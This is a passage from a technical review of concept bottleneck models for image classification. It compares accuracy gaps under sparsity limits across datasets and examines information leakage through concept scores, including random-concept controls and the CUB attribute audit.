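De Santis and colleagues' own model, M-CBM, avoids tying concepts to classes. It takes its concepts from a network already trained on the task, and GPT-4.1 marks each concept as present or absent in up to 1,000 images from across the classes. The table compares its accuracy gaps with those of the other two methods, all with an NEC of 5. The backbones were trained on CUB and ImageNet respectively.

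| Gap with five concepts | CUB | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Label-free CBM | 23.2 | 15.8 |
| VLG-CBM | 0.9 | 3.0 |
| M-CBM | 4.1 | 4.9 |

Label-free CBM's gap on CUB was only 2.4 points in its original results, which used the same kind of bird-trained backbone but 25 to 35 concepts per class. A limit of five concepts per class evidently widens the gap even with that backbone. M-CBM's losses are much smaller and almost equal on the two datasets. Its largest gap, 6.4 points in balanced accuracy, is on seven kinds of skin lesion, so its gap does not rise with class count.

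However, an NEC of 5 is stricter for some datasets than for others. De Santis and colleagues point out that it also caps the total vocabulary at five times the number of classes, which is 35 concepts for the lesions and 5,000 for ImageNet. A class whose images look different from one another may need a large vocabulary even if each image needs only a few concepts. ImageNet's pineapples, for example, may be peeled or growing in a field.

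Their alternative, the number of contributing concepts (NCC), counts concepts per decision. For each image and class, it multiplies every concept score by its weight, ignores the sign, and counts how many of the largest products are needed to reach 95 percent of the total. The NCC is the average of these counts. Switching from an NEC of 5 to an NCC of 5 let M-CBM use 47 lesion concepts instead of 29 and raised its balanced accuracy by 1.2 points. Accuracy rose by about the same amount on CUB and by 1.0 point on ImageNet, so the choice of measure doesn't explain the large differences between methods.

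In a second experiment, De Santis and colleagues changed the quality of the concepts but kept the classes and the backbone the same. They named and labelled the concepts with InternVL3.5, an open vision-language model, instead of GPT-4.1. The averages below cover NCC limits from 5 to 30.

| Concepts named and labelled by | CUB, NCC of 5 | CUB, average | ImageNet, NCC of 5 | ImageNet, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
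| GPT-4.1 | 73.70% | 74.18% | 72.18% | 73.64% |
| InternVL3.5 | 71.40% | 74.02% | 56.76% | 68.76% |

The accuracy lost to the tight limit on ImageNet rises from 1.5 points to 12.0, with the same thousand classes. On CUB it rises only from 0.5 to 2.6. InternVL3.5 gave many concepts similar, generic names, so merging duplicates shortened ImageNet's list from 2,648 concepts to 1,768. The concept layer also predicted the new labels less reliably. The experiment can't separate the effect of vague names from that of poor labels, and the model used for merging changed as well. However, the number of classes clearly doesn't determine how much accuracy a tight limit loses.

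The number of classes may still determine how much poor concepts lower accuracy. De Santis and colleagues suggest that separating ImageNet's classes takes more information than separating CUB's, so leakage through the concept scores can more easily make up for bad concepts on CUB. That would explain why accuracy fell less on CUB than on ImageNet here, whereas Label-free CBM lost more on CUB.

### From five concepts to a hundred

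The limit of five concepts per class is arbitrary, and the effect of changing it on accuracy differs between datasets. *Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Uyterlinde, Mishra and Mettes, 2026) measured accuracy at limits from 5 to 100 and trained a linear probe on each backbone.

Their model, HypCBM, represents images and concepts as points in hyperbolic space, a curved space that expands rapidly away from its centre and so has room for branching hierarchies. General concepts such as "animal" lie near the centre and specific ones lie farther out. Each concept has a cone that opens outwards, and general concepts have wider cones. If φ is the image's angle from the cone's axis and ω is half the cone's width, the concept's score is

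max(0, η − φ/ω),

where η controls how close to the axis an image has to be. Most scores are exactly zero, because most concepts' cones don't contain the image. A sparse linear layer then predicts the class.

The table shows the accuracy gap between HypCBM and the probe on the same backbone, HyCoCLIP, which was trained on 20 million captioned images. The concepts for CUB are the dataset's own attributes, while those for the other datasets come from a language model. SUN397 contains images of 397 kinds of scene.

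| Concepts per class | CIFAR-100 | CUB | SUN397 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32.0 | 45.2 | 26.6 | 47.5 |
| 10 | 21.9 | 37.9 | 17.6 | 30.8 |
| 20 | 15.4 | 32.9 | 10.2 | 21.2 |
| 50 | 6.6 | 21.9 | 6.0 | 13.1 |
| 100 | 4.5 | 15.1 | 4.6 | 8.6 |
| Best result at any limit | 4.1 | 13.4 | 3.6 | 7.3 |

When each class may use only five concepts, the accuracy gaps on CUB and ImageNet are almost equal. As the limit rises, ImageNet's gap shrinks much faster than CUB's. At the best limit for each dataset, about 15 percent of the five-concept gap remains on CIFAR-100, SUN397 and ImageNet, but 30 percent remains on CUB. The number of classes alone can't explain the gaps, since SUN397 has about four times as many classes as CIFAR-100 but a smaller gap at every limit except 100 concepts, where the two are nearly equal.

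Uyterlinde and colleagues say that their approach, HypCBM, is poorly suited to birds because the text vectors for phrases such as "white undertail covert" and "white undertail feather" may be nearly identical even when the difference matters. A standard model with five concepts per class on the same backbone did worse, reaching 2.86 percent accuracy on CUB, compared with 13.5 percent for HypCBM and 0.5 percent for random guessing.

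That figure makes standard CBMs look weaker than they are. The standard model compares image and text vectors in the ordinary way, which doesn't suit a hyperbolic backbone. On an ordinary CLIP trained on the same images, it reached 6.4 percent. Uyterlinde and colleagues call this model Label-free CBM, but by their description it lacks the original's learned concept layer. That difference probably helps explain why Srivastava and colleagues found 31 percent for Label-free CBM at the same limit.

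HypCBM's accuracy on CUB peaks at about 150 active concepts and then falls. Uyterlinde and colleagues consider this a sign of faithfulness, since a model that classifies birds shouldn't be able to use almost all of its concepts, and false detections add noise. They suspect leakage in the standard models, whose accuracy falls only at the highest numbers of active concepts. Overfitting is an equally plausible reason for HypCBM's decline, since CUB has few training images per species and Label-free CBM also overfitted there without its sparsity limit.

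### Thirty concepts per class

At about thirty concepts per class, the differences between datasets are smaller. Du and colleagues tested their model, FCBM, at this limit on both CLIP backbones.

| FCBM's accuracy gap | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CUB | Places365 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 3.0 | 5.4 | 7.5 | 4.2 | 6.8 |
| ViT-L/14 | 0.8 | 3.4 | 4.7 | 4.3 | 3.5 |

FCBM's gap is largest on CUB with both backbones, but it is only about half of Label-free CBM's 14.1 and 9.8 points. FCBM uses the same concepts as Label-free CBM and trains its concept layer with the same objective, so most of the improvement must come from how it chooses the final layer's weights.

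In Label-free CBM, each weight in the final layer is learned separately. FCBM uses a small network to compute a concept's weights for all the classes from its text vector, so concepts with similar meanings tend to get similar weights. This should help when there are few images per species. FCBM also sets most weights to zero during training, so the remaining ones can adjust. When Du and colleagues instead kept only the 30 strongest concepts, accuracy on CUB fell by 12 to 13 points. So roughly half of Label-free CBM's gap on birds at this limit comes from how it selects and weights its concepts, rather than from what the concepts can express.

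Raising FCBM's limit from 30 to 50, 100 or all concepts improved accuracy only slightly, with the clearest gain on Places365. Very long explanations can be unnecessary even on birds. The tree-shaped CBM of Wang and Paschke used an average of 109 concepts per species on CUB, compared with LaBo's 358, and was 0.6 points more accurate. For a short list covering the whole dataset, Stammer and colleagues needed at most 27 concepts to reach 90 percent of their CBM's final accuracy on ten dog breeds.

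## Does a small gap show that the concepts carry the distinctions?

A concept bottleneck model can nearly match its baseline's accuracy even when its concepts are meaningless. When Tapli and colleagues used random letter strings such as "psybxtfoxqxlw" as concepts, a linear CBM correctly classified more than 85 percent of images from 100 ImageNet classes, compared with 91 percent for a linear probe. A small gap is therefore weak evidence that the named concepts distinguish the classes. It is especially weak for datasets with many classes, because their concept lists are usually longer and longer lists allow more leakage.

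### What a score can carry beyond its name

Suppose a dataset has four equally common species of bird, two of which have red bellies. A correct yes-or-no label for "red belly" narrows four species to two, so it carries one bit of information about the species. Now suppose the concept layer gives the two red-bellied species scores of 0.95 and 0.85, and the other two 0.15 and 0.05. Every score is right when rounded to yes or no, but the exact score identifies the species, so it carries two bits, and the bit beyond what the label carries is leakage.

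Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, defines this formally. Let Cᵢ be the true label for concept i, Ĉᵢ the model's score for it, and Y the class, and let I(A; B) be the information that A provides about B. There is task leakage when

I(Ĉᵢ; Y) > I(Cᵢ; Y),

as in the example. There is inter-concept leakage when I(Ĉᵢ; Cⱼ) > I(Cᵢ; Cⱼ), for instance when the score for "red belly" reveals more about black wings than a true label for "red belly" would. Parisini, Chakraborti and Harbron (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, propose a score for each form.

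These quantities are hard to estimate when concept scores are continuous, so much of the evidence comes from control experiments. Researchers make the concepts meaningless, withhold some of them, or limit what a score can depend on, and then measure how much accuracy remains.

### Concept lists that outgrow the features

Label-free CBM's concept list tends to grow with the number of classes, but the number of backbone features grows much less.

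| Dataset | Classes | Concepts | Backbone features | Concepts per feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 128 | 1,024 | 0.13 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 824 | 1,024 | 0.80 |
| CUB | 200 | 211 | 512 | 0.41 |
| Places365 | 365 | 2,202 | 2,048 | 1.08 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 4,505 | 2,048 | 2.20 |

The last column matters because of a theorem by Srivastava and colleagues. Suppose the backbone supplies d features, z, and a linear concept layer turns them into k scores using random, untrained weights. A linear probe computes each class's total as w·z + b. The theorem limits how far the best possible final layer on the k scores will be from that total. The expected squared error is at most

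λ(1 − k/d)‖w‖² if k < d, and 0 if k ≥ d,

where λ is the largest variance of the features in any direction.

The proof relies on the final layer being able to undo the concept layer when there are enough concepts. Suppose there are two features and two meaningless concepts, c₁ = z₁ + z₂ and c₂ = z₁ − z₂. If the probe's total for a class is 3z₁ + z₂, the final layer can reproduce it as 2c₁ + c₂. In general, when k is at least d, a random matrix W<sub>c</sub> almost certainly has a matrix W⁺ that reverses it, so that W⁺W<sub>c</sub>z = z. Giving the concepts the weights (W⁺)ᵀw then reproduces the probe's total for every image. With fewer concepts than features, the concepts cover only k of the d directions in the feature space. A random choice of k directions captures k/d of the squared length of w on average, and the rest is lost.

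Only Places365 and ImageNet have enough concepts for the bound to reach zero. A random layer of the same size would lose 88 percent of w for CIFAR-10, 20 percent for CIFAR-100 and 59 percent for CUB. A trained concept layer is not random, and near-duplicate concepts could make it cover fewer directions than its number of concepts suggests. This matters most for Places365, which has only 154 more concepts than features.

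A long list of concepts can hide a real effect of class count. Suppose a model that used its concepts strictly for what they mean would reach 86 percent accuracy on ten classes and 50 percent on a thousand, while the baselines reach 89 and 76 percent. The gap would grow from 3 points to 26. But if the thousand-class model has enough concepts to reproduce its baseline, its measured gap could be close to zero, and the additional classes would seem not to widen it.

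Something like this probably happened in the earlier comparison by Wang and Paschke. Their flat CBM had almost no gap on ImageNet, the only dataset where its concepts outnumbered the features. Random phrases did about as well there, so the tiny gap doesn't show that the chosen phrases can describe a thousand classes. A tree-shaped model is less prone to this because it splits its concepts among several branching points. On CIFAR-10, it gained less from random phrases than a flat model with the same total number of concepts.

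The theorem shows that suitable final-layer weights exist, but training may not find them. Label-free CBM without a sparsity limit had a gap of 0.3 points on Places365 but 2.0 on ImageNet, even though ImageNet has twice as many concepts per feature.

### Why a sparse final layer can still cause a gap

The weights that undo the concept layer are usually spread over all the concepts, but a sparse final layer allows each class only a few. Each class in Oikarinen and colleagues' ImageNet model uses about 30 of the 4,505 concepts, so its weights can span at most about 30 of the feature space's 2,048 dimensions. Thirty random directions would capture only about 1.5 percent of the squared length of w. Training does far better because it can choose the most useful concepts for each class, but it generally can't reproduce the probe. This is why Label-free CBM can have a gap on ImageNet even though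 its concept layer needn't lose any information.

Srivastava and colleagues tested random concept layers with an average of five concepts per class. The table compares the accuracy of these layers with the earlier baselines for the same kinds of backbone.

| Dataset | Backbone | Random concepts | Accuracy | Baseline | Accuracy gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CLIP | 1,024 | 67.55% | 88.55% | 21.0 |
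| CIFAR-100 | CLIP | 1,024 | 29.52% | 70.19% | 40.7 |
| CUB | CLIP | 512 | 25.37% | 71.00% | 45.6 |
| ImageNet | CLIP | 4,096 | 18.04% | 73.14% | 55.1 |
| CUB | bird-trained | 512 | 68.91% | 76.70% | 7.8 |
| Places365 | ImageNet-trained | 2,048 | 17.57% | 48.56% | 31.0 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-trained | 4,096 | 41.49% | 76.13% | 34.6 |

On ImageNet with CLIP, the concept layer has four random concepts for every feature, so it loses no information. The 55-point gap must come from the final layer, which can use only five concepts per class. Accuracy averaged over limits of 5 to 30 concepts per class is higher, at 39.6 percent, but still far below the probe's.

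The gap also grows with the number of classes, both in the four CLIP rows and in the other three. Vocabulary can't explain this, because the random concepts have no meaning. VLG-CBM and LaBo may therefore show a similar pattern under the same limit partly because five numbers per class separate a thousand classes less well than they separate ten classes, whatever the numbers stand for. The evidence is limited, since four datasets would fall in this order by chance one time in 24, and the number of random concepts also varies.

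On CUB with a bird-trained backbone, five random concepts per species give 68.9 percent accuracy, 15 points more than Label-free CBM reaches with meaningful concepts under the same limit. On CLIP features, random concepts reach only 25 percent. A network trained on the 200 species probably groups the images of each species so tightly that even random directions in its feature space separate the species. High accuracy on such a backbone is therefore poor evidence that the concepts are good, even with only five per class.

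A tight limit on the number of concepts per prediction also can't stop leakage if the training labels for a concept already reveal the class. That is why VLG-CBM still did well on CUB with only one or two concepts per prediction when De Santis and colleagues gave it meaningless phrases such as "bird pizza" as concepts.

### Meaningless strings and a non-linear concept layer

Tapli and colleagues compared three concept lists on their hundred ImageNet classes. A language model given the class names produced the first, the second consisted of words from an article about Roman law, and the third contained 2,500 random strings of letters. For each list, the concept layer learned to reproduce scores from the vision-language model SAIL.

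When the concept layer was linear, the choice of list made little difference. Relevant concepts gave 88.0 percent accuracy, and both irrelevant lists gave more than 85 percent. The 2,500 strings outnumber ResNet-50's 2,048 features, so the theorem helps explain why so little accuracy was lost. In models with short lists or very sparse final layers, however, random concepts do much worse than relevant ones, so Tapli and colleagues' conclusion that linear CBMs bypass their concepts altogether is too strong for those models.

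Irrelevant concepts lowered accuracy by about 25 points when the concept layer contained a ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. This discards some information, so a linear final layer can no longer undo the concept layer. The concept layer probably keeps mostly what helps it predict SAIL's scores, and predicting how well a photograph matches "mancipatio" may not require the details that separate two breeds of dog.

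But the ReLU doesn't eliminate leakage. With relevant concepts, the non-linear model was about 85 percent accurate, so a 25-point drop still leaves it at about 60 percent on a hundred classes, where guessing would give 1 percent. SAIL's scores for meaningless text still vary with the image, and that variation evidently contains information about the class. The non-linear model also learned from the linear probe's outputs, and Tapli and colleagues caution that models trained this way need further testing for leakage.

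Post-hoc CBMs have a similar problem. Schmalwasser and colleagues compared trained concept layers with random ones that had the same number of concepts, and found that the trained layers were only marginally more accurate. As the number of random concepts grew, accuracy approached that of the unconstrained classifier.

### Accuracy when the necessary concepts are missing

Leakage also occurs with short lists of concepts. Almudévar and colleagues withheld concepts that a model would need for its task and checked whether accuracy fell. They kept 64 of 143 attributes for CIFAR-10, the attributes in 12 of 27 groups for CUB, and 20 of 85 attributes for AwA2, a dataset of animals. They also used two sets of artificial images, MPI3D and Shapes3D, in which the model had to identify an object's shape without having all the relevant properties as concepts.

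They compared an ordinary CBM with a strict version designed to make each score carry information only about its own concept. During training, the strict version pulls a yes-or-no concept's score towards 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent, and adds random noise. This makes small variations around the two values an unreliable way to pass on other information.

| Dataset | Unconstrained | Ordinary CBM | Strict CBM |
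|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D | 100.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| Shapes3D | 100.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 72.1% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| CUB | 77.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
| AwA2 | 91.6% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

The ordinary CBM has almost no gap on any of the datasets, despite the missing concepts. On the artificial images, it identifies the shape almost perfectly, even though its concepts alone predict the shape poorly. Comparing it with the strict version shows how much of that accuracy came from leakage.

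On the photographs, the strict CBM's gap is 1.6 points for CIFAR-10 and 3.9 for CUB, but a model that predicts the class from yes-or-no concept values lost 9.8 points on CIFAR-10 and 3.9 on CUB. Since the two methods order the datasets differently, the strict CBM's larger gap on CUB may not mean that leakage was hiding a larger loss on fine distinctions. The strict CBM also didn't remove all the leakage. On CIFAR-10, its scores reduced uncertainty about the withheld attributes by 17.6 percent, compared with 18.5 percent for the ordinary CBM, so the loss without leakage is probably larger than 1.6 points.

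*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Barbiero and colleagues, 2026) gave several methods the same 112 CUB attributes. A CBM trained on human labels predicted the species with an F1 score of 0.69, and Label-free CBM scored 0.68, where 1 is perfect. But the quality of their concept scores was 0.91 for the CBM with human labels and only 0.25 for Label-free CBM. Both models used backbones trained on birds, which probably helped Label-free CBM identify the species from inaccurate concepts, as such backbones helped the random concept layers.

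Debole and colleagues also measured leakage directly. They trained one classifier on the model's scores for a few concepts and another on the true labels for the same concepts. They began with the concepts whose true labels correlate least with the class, then repeated the comparison as they added more strongly correlated ones. The leakage score is the average amount by which the first classifier predicts the class better than the second, on a scale from 0 to 1. Label-free CBM scored 0.64 on a two-class version of Shapes3D but only 0.01 on CUB.

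That low score doesn't show that CUB is free of leakage. The true labels appear to be the usual species-wide ones. If so, each species has its own pattern of attributes, and the full set of labels identifies it perfectly. A model's concept scores can hardly identify species better than that, however much they leak. Labels for individual photographs provide a more demanding test.

### How well do real bird attributes identify species?

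In their audit of CUB, Saralajew and colleagues gave classifiers only the 112 yes-or-no attributes that crowdworkers had recorded for each photograph, not the image. The best classifier, a small neural network, reached 37.5 percent accuracy, slightly ahead of a linear classifier and a method based on decision trees. The accuracy reported for CBMs is commonly 70 percent or more.

The species-wide labels used in training are one likely source of the difference. A model that recognises the species could get every one of these labels right without looking for any of the concepts. The species-wide labels agree with the labels for individual photographs about 82 percent of the time, and still only about 84 percent when the crowdworker was certain. The CBM that Saralajew and colleagues trained matched the species-wide labels more often, 94.8 percent of the time. Some of the extra agreement could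 come from the model correcting crowdworkers' mistakes, but much of it probably comes from predicting attributes that are typical of the species but not visible in the photograph.

Researchers sometimes round scores to yes or no to prevent leakage, but this doesn't help much when the labels are species-wide. A classifier trained on the CBM's graded scores reached 69.0 percent accuracy, and one trained on rounded scores reached 68.5 percent. With labels for individual photographs, rounding lowered accuracy from 57.2 to 52.1 percent.

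Saralajew and colleagues then limited how much of the image each concept score could depend on. They used images 224 pixels wide and BagNet, a type of network whose features each come from a small square patch of the image. To measure how much information about the species the finished scores contained, they trained a linear classifier on them.

| Area behind each feature | Species accuracy from concept scores | Concept accuracy |
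|---|---|---|
| Most or all of the image | 72.1% | 95.8% |
| 33-pixel patch | 42.8% | 90.4% |
| 17-pixel patch | 32.0% | 84.0% |
| 9-pixel patch | 15.9% | 76.2% |

With 33-pixel patches, species accuracy falls by 29 points but concept accuracy falls by only 5. Saralajew and colleagues conclude that most of the species information in ordinary concept scores comes from outside the local patch. For example, a model with access to the whole bird can raise the score for "yellow wing" because the head belongs to a species with yellow wings.

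The drop from 72 to 43 percent may overstate the leakage, because switching to BagNet also changes the network and may give it weaker features. Saralajew and colleagues accept that changing the backbone may alter more than the visible area. Patches limit ordinary classifiers too, and the earlier classifier on raw patch features reached only 47.8 percent. The result is clearer when the training changes but the 33-pixel patches stay. When Saralajew and colleagues trained the concept scores to predict the species as well, species accuracy rose from 43 to 55 percent, even though the scores described the bird less accurately, with concept accuracy falling from 90 to 71 percent.

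Even small patches don't ensure that a score comes from the right part of the bird. With species-wide labels, the patch that produced the score was close to the correct part for 80 percent of head concepts but only 18 percent of body concepts. With labels for individual photographs, the figures were 59 and 46 percent. With species-wide labels, blurring the head changed the predicted species 49 percent of the time, while blurring other parts changed it 14 percent of the time.

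Concept accuracy doesn't measure how much species information the scores contain. In an ordinary CBM, a score depends on the lengths of the image's feature vector and the concept's weight vector, and on the angle between them. When Saralajew and colleagues fixed the lengths in one such model, concept accuracy fell only from 82.8 to 81.6 percent, but species accuracy fell from 39.8 to 3.4 percent. Scores based only on angles can still work, as they did in the patch experiment, but the models there had separate features for each concept.

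### Why 37.5 percent is not a ceiling

A CBM could legitimately exceed 37.5 percent by judging the attributes more reliably than the crowdworkers, who sometimes marked parts that weren't visible. In the earlier example of two species that differ in five attributes, misjudging 10 percent of attributes instead of 18 percent cut confusion between the species to about a fifth of its previous level. With 199 possible wrong answers, such improvements could add up to a large difference in accuracy.

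Graded scores can also carry legitimate evidence that yes-or-no labels discard. Two sparrow species may both have brown backs, but one may be consistently darker. A score that reflects the shade provides more information about the species than a "brown back" label does, so it formally counts as leakage. Many people would still accept the shade as part of the concept. Saralajew and colleagues therefore treat 37.5 percent as the middle of a range rather than a strict limit. Their most restricted model, trained on labels for individual photographs, reached only 25 percent, so removing possible sources of leakage may also remove useful evidence about the attributes.

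The attribute list is also incomplete, since 112 attributes can't describe everything that distinguishes 200 species. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is often necessary when concepts are missing. For example, if a list for classifying animals leaves out "scales", a model limited to the listed concepts may not recognise reptiles reliably. In his experiments on CUB, reducing the number of concepts hurt independent CBMs more than models that allow more task leakage. An independent CBM's final layer learns from true concept labels, so it can't learn to use the additional information in the predicted scores.

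By this argument, a CBM that prevents leakage may have a large gap because its concept list is incomplete, even if it uses the listed concepts well. Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if the model remains accurate and correcting its concepts still improves its predictions. He proposes training the model to classify well when all its concept scores are replaced with the correct values, so that it doesn't depend on leakage that a correction would remove.

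Saralajew and colleagues agree that leakage can be benign, but want to know where the additional accuracy comes from before crediting it to the concepts. That credit is doubtful when a concept's score relies on the wrong part of the bird. If the score for "yellow wing" comes mostly from the head, the final layer learns to use it as evidence about the head. A person who looks at the wing and corrects the score therefore changes the model's evidence about the head. Saralajew and colleagues did not test such corrections, so it is unclear how often they would lead to the wrong species.
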